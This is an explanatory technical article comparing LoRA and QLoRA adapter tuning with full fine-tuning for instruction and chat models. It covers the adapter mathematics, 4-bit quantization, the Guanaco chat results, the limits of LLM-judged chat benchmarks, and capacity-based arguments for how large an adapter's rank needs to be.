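# LoRA and QLoRA adapters compared with full fine-tuning for instruction and chat models

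## How adapter tuning works and what "enough" can mean

Developers build a chat assistant in two stages. They first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on a very large body of text, then train it further on conversations and on judgments of which responses people prefer. The second stage can change every weight in the model, which is called full fine-tuning, or leave the pretrained weights fixed and train a small addition to them. The best-known addition is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in *LoRA* (2021). QLoRA trains the same kind of adapter on a frozen model stored in 4-bit precision.

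Adapters are attractive because they need less memory and storage. Full fine-tuning has to keep the weights in memory, along with a gradient and some running averages for each one. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file saved for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Researchers disagree about how much, if at all, adapters reduce the quality of the resulting assistant, partly because they have tested "as good as full fine-tuning" in different ways.

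### Weight matrices and full fine-tuning

A weight matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. A layer multiplies a vector x, the list of numbers that represents a token at that point, by the matrix W to get a new vector h = Wx. Most current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has four attention matrices (query, key, value and output), which move information between tokens, and two or three feed-forward (MLP) matrices, which transform each token's vector separately. The MLP matrices hold most of the weights.

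In full fine-tuning, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error on a batch of examples, then adjusts all the weights to reduce that error. After thousands of steps, a weight matrix W has become W + ΔW, where ΔW is the weight update. ΔW has the same shape as W, and its values are unrestricted.

Instruction tuning applies such training to prompts paired with good responses, to make those responses more probable. Chat tuning does the same with whole conversations. Preference tuning usually comes afterwards and uses judgments of which of two responses to a prompt is better. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward, often from a reward model trained on these judgments. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the judged pairs without a reward model, raising the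 probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. All of these methods can use full fine-tuning or an adapter.

### The LoRA equation

LoRA replaces each chosen matrix W with

W' = W + (alpha/r)BA

If W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, so BA has the same shape as W. (Some papers swap the letters A and B.) Training changes only A and B. A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so BA is zero and the model is initially identical to the pretrained one. The first training step changes only B, because the gradient for A is multiplied by B, which is still zero. Both matrices change from the second step on. After training, a developer can add the scaled product BA to W and store the sum, and the model then runs as fast as a fully fine-tuned one.

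The number r is the rank. What it limits is easiest to see by writing the product as a sum, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article of September 2025 from the AI company of that name, does:

BA = b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + … + bᵣaᵣᵀ

Each piece reduces the incoming vector x to one number (how far x points along aᵢ) and adds that multiple of bᵢ to the output. A rank-16 adapter therefore computes at most 16 numbers from the input and changes the output along at most 16 directions, however large the matrix is, while full fine-tuning has no such limit.

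LoRA multiplies the adapter's output by alpha/r, where alpha is a scaling factor and r is the adapter's rank. With alpha at 32, the multiplier is 2 at rank 16 and 0.125 at rank 256. Some researchers keep alpha fixed as they raise the rank, while others set it to 2r so that the multiplier stays at 2.

The third choice is the target modules, the matrices that receive adapters. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, mostly the query and value ones, and froze the MLP matrices for simplicity. Current practice is to adapt every matrix in every layer. This choice affects results, which complicates comparisons between papers that adapted different matrices.

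A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a size that occurs in models of about 7 billion weights, has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter on it has 4096 × 16 numbers in B and 16 × 4096 in A, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. At rank 256 the share is 12.5%. At rank 2048 the adapter has as many trainable numbers as the matrix, but its update can span only half of the 4096 possible directions.

### Why researchers expected a low rank to work

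The idea goes back to experiments on how many adjustable numbers a training problem needs. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) restricted training to random slices of the space of all weights. Training adjusted only a short list of d numbers, and a fixed random projection spread these over all D weights. The problem's measured intrinsic dimension is the smallest d at which good solutions appear. The paper measured this dimension for image recognition and some reinforcement-learning tasks.

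*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to pretrained language models. With RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million weights, 207 trained numbers were enough to reach 90% of the full fine-tuning score on MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. QQP, which asks the same about pairs of questions, took 774. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers, and the measured dimension of a task fell as pretraining went on. The 90% threshold is lenient, though. If full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, 76.5% would count as enough, and a chat model that fell short by that much would be plainly worse.

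This inspired Hu and colleagues to propose a different hypothesis, that the update to each weight matrix has a low rank. Their hypothesis was a guess, because a random projection of a few hundred numbers generally produces a full-rank update, since each number changes every weight at once. The 2020 experiments measured only how many free numbers fine-tuning needs, not the rank of the update.

Hu and colleagues tested the hypothesis on GLUE, a collection of short language-understanding tasks that includes MRPC and QQP; on WikiSQL, where the model turns a question into a database query; and on SAMSum, where it summarizes a short staged chat. With GPT-3, full fine-tuning reached 73.8% on WikiSQL, while LoRA reached 73.4% with 4.7 million trainable parameters and 74.0% with 37.7 million. Results varied by about half a point between runs. On SAMSum, LoRA scored one to two points higher than full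 fine-tuning on a measure of word overlap with the reference summary. Changing the rank had little effect. With adapters on the query and value matrices, WikiSQL accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64.

That is good evidence about those tasks but much weaker evidence about modern chat models. GLUE requires a label or a score, WikiSQL one query in a fixed format, and SAMSum a few sentences about a supplied text. An assistant has to handle all kinds of requests, over several turns, with no single right answer. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) adds that classification tasks like those in GLUE are trivial for models with billions of weights, so they leave little room for a difference to show. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also notes a gap between the original tests and current work on models such as Llama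 3 and Qwen3.

The baselines are also somewhat suspect. On MNLI, the GLUE task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-3 scored 89.5% after full fine-tuning and 91.7% with LoRA. Training only the bias vectors gave 91.0%. That method is far cruder than full fine-tuning, so the full fine-tuning run was probably not as good as it could have been.

Hu and colleagues did not claim that a small rank would always be enough. In a footnote, they expect retraining the whole model to beat a low-rank adapter on a hypothetical task in a language other than the one used for pretraining. The later dispute is largely about whether turning a pretrained model into an assistant is more like training it on WikiSQL or more like teaching it a new language.

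### Four senses of "enough"

An adapter could be enough in at least four senses, and a result about one of them need not carry over to the others.

The loosest meaning of "enough" is that the adapter-tuned and fully tuned models score the same, within noise, on conversation tests. This is what most people who deploy an assistant care about.

Equal held-out loss is a finer measure. The loss is calculated on good responses that were not in the training data. It is the average, over all their tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each token, so lower is better. Because it uses every token, it can show differences too small to change a grade. Thinking Machines measured log loss in its supervised experiments because it gives cleaner curves than tests that sample answers from the model. However, because the loss is an average, two models can have the same loss while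 being good at different tokens.

Equal behaviour outside the tuning data means that the adapter-tuned and fully fine-tuned models perform alike on inputs that the conversations did not cover. Biderman and colleagues, for instance, trained models on code and mathematics, then used multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science to measure how much of their pretrained ability they had lost. The two models can differ because the adapter-tuned one forgets less, which few users would mind.

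Strictest of all is the same change to the weights, meaning that (alpha/r)BA comes close to the ΔW of full fine-tuning. Researchers can check how close any adapter could come by a singular value decomposition, which splits ΔW into pieces of the form baᵀ and sorts them by size, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ and so on. The best possible copy of rank r keeps the r largest pieces, and it captures this share of the update's squared size:

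(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

If the size of ΔW is spread over a thousand rank-one components, a rank-16 adapter cannot reproduce it. Two full fine-tuning runs with different random seeds would not match exactly either, so in practice the comparison is between the size and structure of the updates.

Identical weights would guarantee the other three kinds of equality. The reverse does not hold, as a toy case shows. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and every question in a chat test happens to activate only the first input, so that x = (x₁, 0). Full fine-tuning changes the matrix by

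ΔW = [1 0; 0 1]

(the semicolon separates the rows), which has rank 2. A rank-1 adapter changes it by

ΔW = [1 0; 0 0]

On every test question, both updates add (x₁, 0) to the output, so the two models give the same answers and get the same score, although the second update lacks half of the first. Their outputs differ on an input of (0, 1), so the models differ in their behavior outside the tuning data as well as in their weights. If no text ever activated the second input coordinate, the models would behave the same on all text and only their weights would differ.

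The test in this example determines two of the four numbers in the update and leaves the other two free. Large models have far more freedom of this kind. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) explains that when a model has many more parameters than the data require, the settings that fit the data perfectly should form a large set. It defines the intrinsic dimension as the total number of parameters minus the dimension of that set. A model with a million parameters and a 999,000-dimensional set of perfect solutions would have an intrinsic dimension of 1,000. Full fine-tuning and an adapter may reach different points in that set. Biderman and colleagues allow for this possibility, noting that reproducing a weight update may require a higher rank than performing the task.

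### What the chat tests measure

Most of the chat scores in this literature come from two tests. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of them, MT-bench, which has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and roleplay. A judge model, originally GPT-4, grades each answer out of 10, and the score is the average over all 160 answers.

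AlpacaEval gives a fixed set of 805 instructions to the tested model and a baseline model. A judge model compares the two responses to each instruction, and the score is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's response.

The judges have known biases, and the worst is a preference for longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the same version of GPT-4 to be concise or detailed, and its AlpacaEval score ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. They then used a regression to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both responses had been equally long. This correction narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6% and made the ranking of models agree better with Chatbot Arena, where human users vote. Older AlpacaEval results lack the correction, so a tuning method that merely produces longer answers can look better on them.

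A chat score can also fail to reflect much of what a model has learned. Zheng and colleagues tuned one copy of a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model on about 3,000 selected conversations and another on a collection with about 77 times as many tokens. Their chat scores on MT-bench were 5.95 and 6.00, but their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were 37.3 and 47.1.

GPT-4 is also a less reliable judge when two models are close in quality. Overall, it agreed with human experts in 85% of the cases where neither called a tie, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another. Agreement was nearly 100% for very unequal pairs but about 70% for close ones, where chance would give 50%. An adapter and full fine-tuning are likely to produce a close pair when they start from the same pretrained model and use the same conversations. One extra point on 16 of the 160 MT-bench answers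 would also be enough to produce a gap of 0.1 in the score.

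## The case that a small adapter is enough: QLoRA and the Guanaco chatbots

In *QLORA* (2023), Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues at the University of Washington extended the use of adapters from short tasks with one right answer to chatbots. They trained more than 1,000 models, most of them by attaching LoRA adapters to a frozen model in 4-bit precision, and reported that this method preserves the performance of full fine-tuning in 16-bit precision. They also reported that their best chatbot, Guanaco 65B (65 billion weights), reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a chat test after 24 hours of training on one GPU.

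The second claim depends on the first. The QLoRA paper compares QLoRA with full fine-tuning on models small enough to fine-tune fully, concludes that QLoRA loses no performance, and then presents chatbots at sizes where it has no fully fine-tuned model for comparison. The Guanaco scores therefore show how good an adapter-tuned chatbot can be, but the paper's evidence on whether full fine-tuning would have made a better one comes from the smaller experiments.

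### Fitting a 65B model on one GPU

Full fine-tuning of LLaMA 65B, the largest language model Meta released in early 2023, takes more than 780 GB of GPU memory. Each weight needs 12 bytes: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for its gradient and 8 for the optimizer's two running averages. An ordinary LoRA adapter removes nearly all the gradients and averages, but the frozen weights still take up 130 GB. QLoRA also shrinks the frozen weights, bringing the total under 48 GB, the memory of a single professional GPU.

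A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. To store a weight matrix in 4 bits, QLoRA splits it into blocks of 64 weights and divides each block by its largest absolute value, so that every weight lies between −1 and 1. It then rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 fixed levels and stores the number of that level, along with one scaling constant for the block. Multiplying the level by the constant approximates the original weight.

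QLoRA's data type, 4-bit NormalFloat (NF4), spaces its 16 levels unevenly. The weights of a pretrained model roughly follow a normal distribution around zero, so evenly spaced levels would leave those near the ends almost unused. NF4 takes its levels from the quantiles of a normal distribution, so each level should serve about the same number of weights. Neighbouring levels are 0.08 to 0.09 apart around zero and about 0.3 apart at the ends. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.08 and another weight is 0.03. Dividing the second weight by the largest gives 0.03/0.08 = 0.375. The nearest level is 0.338, so the program later recovers 0.338 × 0.08 = 0.027.

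Dettmers and colleagues tested the assumption of normally distributed weights on LLaMA 7B. A statistical test rejected it for 7.5% of the neurons, compared with the 5% expected by chance, so it holds for nearly all of them. Across four families of models with up to 13 billion weights, average perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was also better with NF4, at 27.41, than with 4-bit integers, at 34.34.

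The scaling constants take up memory as well. One 32-bit constant for every 64 weights adds 32/64 = 0.5 bits per weight. Double quantization compresses the constants themselves to 8 bits, in groups of 256, with one 32-bit constant for each group. The overhead becomes

8/64 + 32/(64 × 256) = 0.127 bits per weight

which saves about 3 GB on a 65B model.

Paged optimizers handle brief peaks in memory use. When the GPU runs out of memory, the program moves the optimizer's running averages to the computer's main memory and fetches them when it next updates the adapter. This matters most for the 33B model, which needs 24.7 GB, slightly more than a 24 GB consumer card has.

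During training, each layer computes

h = W̃x + (alpha/r)BAx

where W̃ is the 16-bit approximation that the program recovers from the 4-bit weights each time it uses them. The error signal has to travel back through W̃ to reach the adapters in earlier layers, but the program computes weight gradients only for A and B, and the 4-bit weights never change. Because the rounding errors in W̃ are present throughout training, A and B can learn to compensate for some of them. The authors believe that this is how QLoRA recovers what the model loses when its weights go from 16 bits to 4.

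The adapter itself uses very little memory. On LLaMA 7B, an adapter with 0.2% as many parameters as the model takes up 26 MB, against 5,048 MB for the 4-bit weights. QLoRA could therefore adapt every linear layer, which was necessary in its experiments to match full fine-tuning.

### How the Guanaco models were made

The training conversations came from OASST1, which volunteers wrote for the Open Assistant project. It has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, often with several ranked replies to the same message. Dettmers and colleagues kept only the top-ranked reply at each point, which left fewer than 10,000 examples (9,209 or 9,846, depending on the version of the paper).

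They trained LLaMA models of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights on these conversations, using adapters of rank 64 and an alpha of 16, which gives the adapter a multiplier of 0.25. Training each model took 1,875 batches of 16 examples, or about three passes over the data. They used only supervised training, to keep the objective the same across all their datasets, although the Open Assistant project had designed the collection for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

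At rank 64, the adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix has 524,288 trainable parameters, 3.1% as many as the matrix itself. That is small compared with full fine-tuning, but far larger than the rank-1 adapters that were enough for GPT-3 on WikiSQL, and it is a lot of capacity for fewer than 10,000 conversations.

### The chat scores

The main test was the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 read one answer from ChatGPT and one from the model being tested, and scored both out of ten. The model's result is its total score as a percentage of ChatGPT's. GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first, so the QLoRA paper reports the average of both orders. Guanaco 65B got 96.7% with ChatGPT's answer first and 101.9% with its own first, which average to 99.3%.

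QLoRA also reports tournaments in which a judge picked the better of two answers. The results were converted to Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. Human raters and GPT-4 each judged a tournament on the Vicuna prompts, and GPT-4 judged another on 953 user messages from the part of OASST1 held out from training.

| Model | Vicuna score, % of ChatGPT (95% interval) | Elo, human raters, Vicuna prompts | Elo, GPT-4, Vicuna prompts | Elo, GPT-4, OASST1 prompts |
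|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 114.5 (±2.6) | 1176 | 1348 | 1294 |
| Guanaco 65B | 99.3 (±4.4) | 1023 | 1022 | 1008 |
| Guanaco 33B | 97.8 (±4.4) | 1009 | 992 | 1002 |
| Vicuna 13B | 94.9 (±4.5) | 984 | 974 | 936 |
| Guanaco 13B | 90.4 (±5.2) | 975 | 913 | 885 |
| Guanaco 7B | 87.0 (±5.4) | 1010 | 879 | 860 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 100 | 916 | 966 | 1015 |
| Bard | 94.8 (±4.1) | 909 | 902 | – |

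These results were remarkable for a model trained in a day on one GPU, but they are imprecise. The interval for Guanaco 65B runs from 94.9% to 103.7%, and its lower end equals the score of Vicuna 13B, a fully fine-tuned model a fifth of its size. The QLoRA paper warns that the intervals are wide and recommends the Elo ratings instead.

But the Elo ratings have a problem too, because human raters and GPT-4 disagreed about Guanaco 7B. Human raters put it third, one point above the 33B version and 94 points above ChatGPT, while GPT-4 put it last on the same 80 prompts. Agreement on single comparisons was also weak. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42 among the human raters and 0.25 between GPT-4 and the human majority.

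Human raters probably scored the Guanaco chatbots with 7 billion and 33 billion weights as equally good because 80 prompts were not enough for them to detect the difference. On the MMLU knowledge test, Guanaco 7B scored 36.6% and Guanaco 33B scored 57.0%. If the raters missed a gap that large between two adapter-tuned models, they would probably also miss a modest gap between an adapter and full fine-tuning.

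### Better chat with the same knowledge

The MMLU scores also contain what may be the best argument in the paper for small adapters. Guanaco training hardly changed them:

| MMLU accuracy, % | 7B | 13B | 33B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA before tuning | 35.1 | 46.9 | 57.8 | 63.4 |
| Guanaco | 36.6 | 46.4 | 57.0 | 62.2 |
| Tuned on FLAN v2 instead | 44.5 | 51.4 | 59.2 | 63.9 |

Dettmers and colleagues did not give the untuned models a chat score, but other results suggest that the gain was large. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), untuned LLaMA 13B scored 2.61 out of 10 on MT-bench and Guanaco 33B scored 6.53. The difference in size is hardly enough to explain the gap, since Vicuna 13B, which was fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, scored 6.39.

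Changing only the training data, while keeping the same pretrained weights and kind of adapter, had a similarly large effect on chat scores. FLAN v2 is a collection of 1,836 tasks, many of them academic. A 65B model tuned on it with QLoRA beat Guanaco 65B on MMLU by 1.7 points but got only 48.4% on the Vicuna benchmark, about half of Guanaco's score.

So fewer than 10,000 conversations can turn a pretrained model into a good chatbot without adding to its knowledge, at least as measured by MMLU. If the knowledge is already in the frozen weights and tuning mostly teaches the model how to answer, the change to the weights may well be simple enough for an adapter. This is still an inference, because full fine-tuning on the same conversations might have produced a better chatbot with equally little change in its MMLU score.

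### What the authors compared with full fine-tuning

The largest comparison in the QLoRA paper measures the MMLU accuracy of LLaMA models of all four sizes after training on FLAN v2 or on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers generated by an OpenAI model. Average accuracy was 53.0% in 16-bit precision, 53.1% with NF4 and double quantization, and 52.2% with a simpler 4-bit format. In individual cases, NF4 ranged from 1.3 points lower than 16-bit (33B on FLAN v2) to 1.4 points higher (65B on FLAN v2).

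The 16-bit models in this comparison are all LoRA models, and none is fully fine-tuned. The experiment is good evidence that storing the frozen weights in 4 bits barely lowers an adapter's MMLU score, since it covers eight pairs of models up to 65B. The QLoRA paper nonetheless cites it as support for the finding that QLoRA replicates both 16-bit LoRA and full fine-tuning.

Other researchers have interpreted the QLoRA results the same way. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) found QLoRA behind full fine-tuning on AlpacaEval, and suggested that its results differed because the QLoRA paper had compared the two methods mainly on MMLU. An October 2025 survey, *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models*, still credits QLoRA with fine-tuning a 65B model at "full 16-bit performance".

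The comparisons that include full fine-tuning mostly use older and smaller models. One set uses RoBERTa-large on the GLUE tasks. The other uses Google's T5 models on Super-NaturalInstructions, where each task comes with a written instruction and the score (ROUGE-L) measures word overlap with a reference answer. The adapters had rank 16 for the smaller T5 models and rank 64 for the two largest. Where the table gives two scores for full fine-tuning, the second is from QLoRA's own replication.

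| Model | Full fine-tuning | 16-bit LoRA | QLoRA with NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 88.6 / 88.6 | 88.8 | not run |
| T5 80M | 40.1 / 40.0 | 40.5 | 40.4 |
| T5 250M | 42.1 / 42.2 | 42.6 | 42.7 |
| T5 780M | 48.0 / 47.3 | 47.1 | 47.7 |
| T5 3B | 54.3 / 54.9 | 55.4 | 55.3 |
| T5 11B | 62.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 |

Up to 3 billion weights, the adapters match full fine-tuning, with differences mostly no larger than those between the two full fine-tuning runs. At 11 billion weights, full fine-tuning is 1.1 points ahead of QLoRA. The QLoRA paper claims equality only up to 3B and does not replicate the 11B score, so the gap is weak evidence. Still, it matters because 11B is the largest model for which the paper has a full fine-tuning score.

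*QLoRA* (2023) comes closer to a modern chatbot by comparing full fine-tuning of LLaMA 7B on Alpaca with QLoRA adapters trained on the same data. The experiment is in the main text of the preprint and in an appendix of the conference version. Unlike Hu and colleagues' experiments, it included a search over learning rates and batch sizes for full fine-tuning. The standard Alpaca settings turned out to be poor, so the comparison used the better ones found in the search. QLoRA adapters on every layer still matched full fine-tuning, and changing their rank made no difference.

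This is real evidence for adapters, on a model that people then used for chat, but it is limited. The result is a plot of a few runs with no table of scores, and the measure is again ROUGE-L. Two excellent answers to an open-ended request can share few words, so overlap with one reference is a poor guide to which chatbot a user would prefer.

The QLoRA preprint acknowledges that, because of the cost, it did not show that QLoRA matches full fine-tuning for the 33B and 65B models. Yet its section on broader impacts says QLoRA makes it possible to fine-tune models of these two sizes without degrading performance relative to full fine-tuning. The abstract also makes this stronger claim.

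They also never fully fine-tuned a LLaMA model on OASST1. At 65B, this would have needed the 780 GB of GPU memory that QLoRA was designed to avoid. At 7B, it was presumably feasible, since they had already fully fine-tuned that model on Alpaca. Comparing Guanaco 7B with a fully fine-tuned version would have directly tested whether using an adapter reduced chat quality.

Comparisons with the rival chatbots cannot fill this gap, because neither isolates the effect of the adapter. Vicuna 13B is a full fine-tune of the same pretrained LLaMA model as Guanaco 13B, and it scored higher (94.9% against 90.4%, with overlapping intervals). But it was trained on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, which may have prepared it better for a test that uses ChatGPT's answers as the standard. Open Assistant 33B started from LLaMA 33B and used the same OASST1 collection as Guanaco 33B, and it scored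 78.1% against Guanaco's 97.8%. (The preprint gives 94.9% for Open Assistant, apparently because the row repeats Vicuna's figures.) But its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, so the difference in scores may not come from the adapter.

### What the chat tests reward

In the same month as the QLoRA preprint, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at UC Berkeley published evidence that such chat tests can be badly misleading, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers, and asked about 70 crowd workers to compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

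Results on knowledge tests were very different. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 31 and untuned LLaMA 13B scored 20. Training on a broad set of ChatGPT conversations lowered LLaMA 13B's score to 15 and the 7B model's score from 17 to 10. Using a larger base model improved scores, but adding more training data did not.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT in those cases used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The crowd workers often missed factual errors in answers written in this style, and GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

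Guanaco is not an imitation model in this sense. Volunteers wrote its training conversations, under guidelines that forbade the use of GPT models. So Gudibande and colleagues give no reason to doubt the data, but their results do cast doubt on the test. Guanaco got its 99.3% from the same kind of judge, and the authors' own examples show that it could be confidently wrong. The 65B model named the wrong singer in answer to an obscure question about a song, and it declared 1833 to be a prime number. (It is 3 × 13 × 47. The factorization that the paper prints as the correct one is also wrong.)

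This criticism weakens the case for adapters in one way and supports it in another. Lists, tone and length are probably among the easiest things for a model to learn, so an adapter could match full fine-tuning on a test that mostly rewards them and still fall short on harder material. But Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning just teaches it to use them. If so, most of what an adapter needs to learn from ordinary chat tuning is style.

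In June 2023, a month after the QLoRA preprint, LMSYS retested Guanaco on MT-bench, a more demanding chat evaluation that adds a follow-up to each question. Guanaco 65B scored 6.41, which is 81% of the 7.94 scored by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in the QLoRA tests. The follow-ups were part of the difficulty. Guanaco 33B's score fell from 6.88 on first questions to 6.18 on follow-ups, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell only from 8.08 to 7.81.

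Human votes also favored Guanaco less in Chatbot Arena than in the QLoRA paper. The paper's human ratings imply that Guanaco 33B would beat ChatGPT 63% of the time, while its Arena rating of 1065, against ChatGPT's 1130, implies about 41%. The Vicuna scores include a further advantage, from answer length, that Dubois and colleagues' 2024 correction removes.

None of this shows that the adapter is at fault. On MT-bench, Guanaco 65B was level with the fully fine-tuned Vicuna 13B (6.39), a much smaller model, but Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, so the two differed in training data as well as fine-tuning method. Guanaco 65B also scored slightly below Guanaco 33B, although both had adapters of the same rank and the same training data.

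## The case that adapters match full tuning until their capacity runs out

In *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines made a direct comparison, which Guanaco lacked. They tuned the same pretrained models on the same data with adapters and with full fine-tuning, then compared the log loss. They concluded that an adapter learns as fast as full fine-tuning and reaches the same loss if it has enough capacity for the information in the data. If they are right, the adapter rank a chat model needs depends mainly on how much data it is tuned on.

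### The loss curves

The researchers trained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The two training sets were Tulu3, a broad collection of instructions and responses, and part of OpenThoughts3, a collection of worked reasoning. Each run made a single pass over the data, so repeated examples could not have lowered the loss. The researchers tried adapter ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate at each rank and for full fine-tuning. The best learning rate for an adapter was about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both would have put one method at a disadvantage.

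With full fine-tuning, the loss fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the steps lowered it by about the same amount. High-rank adapters followed almost the same line. Lower-rank adapters followed it at first, but then their loss kept falling more slowly. This slowdown came earlier at lower ranks.

The results were less consistent for the model with 1 billion weights, where high-rank adapters did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other. Thinking Machines suggests that this may be random variation in how LoRA performs on different datasets. That is plausible, since the differences go in both directions, but the article plots the losses without listing their values, so it is hard to judge how large the differences are.

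Thinking Machines draws on earlier theoretical work to explain why even a rank-4 adapter can sometimes keep pace with full fine-tuning. Only B changes at first, and its gradient is the gradient for W multiplied by the random matrix Aᵀ, so the adapter works with a random projection of the gradient that full fine-tuning would use. Random projections roughly preserve dot products, and the dot product of two tokens' gradients determines how much a small training step on one token changes the model's prediction of the other. Early in training, both methods should therefore generalize from one example to another in much the same way. Thinking Machines adds that this holds only if the adapters cover the layers with most of the weights.

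Dividing alpha by r also makes the start of training the same at every rank. Each of the r pieces of BA has the same expected first update, and dividing by r averages them, so the expected result does not depend on r. The early training curves for different ranks were so close that the researchers worried a bug was making the program ignore the rank.

### Counting bits

This reasoning applies only to the start of training. To explain when an adapter falls behind, Thinking Machines compares how much information the adapter can store with how much the training data contains.

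Earlier research found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter when trained for a very long time on synthetic datasets built to contain a known amount of information. A rank-256 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has 0.70 billion parameters, so at this rate it could store 1.4 billion bits. The number of parameters is proportional to the rank, so a rank-1 adapter could store about 5.5 million bits.

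The information in the data is harder to estimate, but the training loss gives an upper bound. A model that assigns a token probability p can encode that token in −log₂ p bits. Suppose two people have the same pretrained model and training program. The sender encodes the first batch with the model's probabilities, the receiver decodes it, and both train their copies on it before moving to the next. After one epoch, the receiver has the whole dataset. The number of bits sent equals the sum of the token losses, each measured in bits before the model trained on that token's batch. Someone who already has the pretrained model therefore needs at most that many bits to reconstruct the data.

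The loss on such datasets is usually around 1 bit per token, or 0.69 nats (the same quantity measured with natural logarithms). An adapter should then have enough room whenever

2 × (adapter parameters) ≥ 1 × (response tokens)

By this count, the rank-256 adapter has room for 1.4 billion response tokens and the rank-1 adapter for 5.5 million. Prompt tokens don't count, because the model is not trained to predict them.

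Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer*, the documentation for its training service, recommends at least one adapter parameter per response token, twice as many as the inequality requires, and calls this rule a very rough approximation. It also treats an adapter as a random projection that happens to be efficient to run. On this view, a low rank is a problem mainly because it leaves too few parameters.

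Thinking Machines acknowledges that the bound is loose. The bound gives the capacity needed to memorize the dataset perfectly, but a chat model only has to learn what helps on new prompts. Suppose a user asks for a cat name and the model gives each of eight names a probability of 1/8. The name in the training data adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits to the loss, but the tuned model doesn't need to memorize it. Conversations contain many such arbitrary choices, so the capacity they require may be far below the bound. The article leaves measuring that capacity to future work.

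An adapter with enough capacity may still learn slowly. The 2-bit figure is a limit reached after long training, and two adapters that could both store a dataset may need very different numbers of steps to learn from it. The claim that adapters learn as fast as full fine-tuning therefore depends on the measured curves rather than the bit count.

### How much an adapter stores

The 2-bit figure came from whole networks, and an adapter might store less per parameter because it can act only through a frozen model. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured this in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* by training adapters on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries log₂ 2048 = 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. No pattern in the data would let a model predict an unseen sequence, so if the tuned model can encode a sequence in 100 bits, the adapter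 has stored the other 604.

Tan and colleagues found that full fine-tuning of a very small model, with 2.2 million weights, stored 3.95 bits per parameter, compared with 3.40 for a rank-16 adapter and 2.39 for a rank-1 adapter. On the pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, rank-1 adapters stored between 2.0 and 2.5 bits per parameter, and these numbers were still rising when training stopped. The premise of 2 bits per parameter therefore looks about right for adapters, and even somewhat low at higher ranks. It is less reliable for adapters on attention matrices alone, which stored much less on the 0.5B model. Tan and colleagues tested no model larger than 1.5B.

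Their experiment also shows how slowly an adapter fills up. They trained a rank-1 adapter on the 0.5B model, using 3,200 sequences in batches of 64. After 40 passes over the data (2,000 steps), it had stored about 1.1 bits per parameter, and it needed around 320 passes to reach 2.2. Random tokens are harder to learn than real text, so these numbers do not carry over directly to chat tuning. But a low-rank adapter that falls behind within a single pass over Tulu3 is probably far from full. It is more likely learning less from each new example than a larger adapter would, which would explain why its loss keeps falling after it leaves the common curve.

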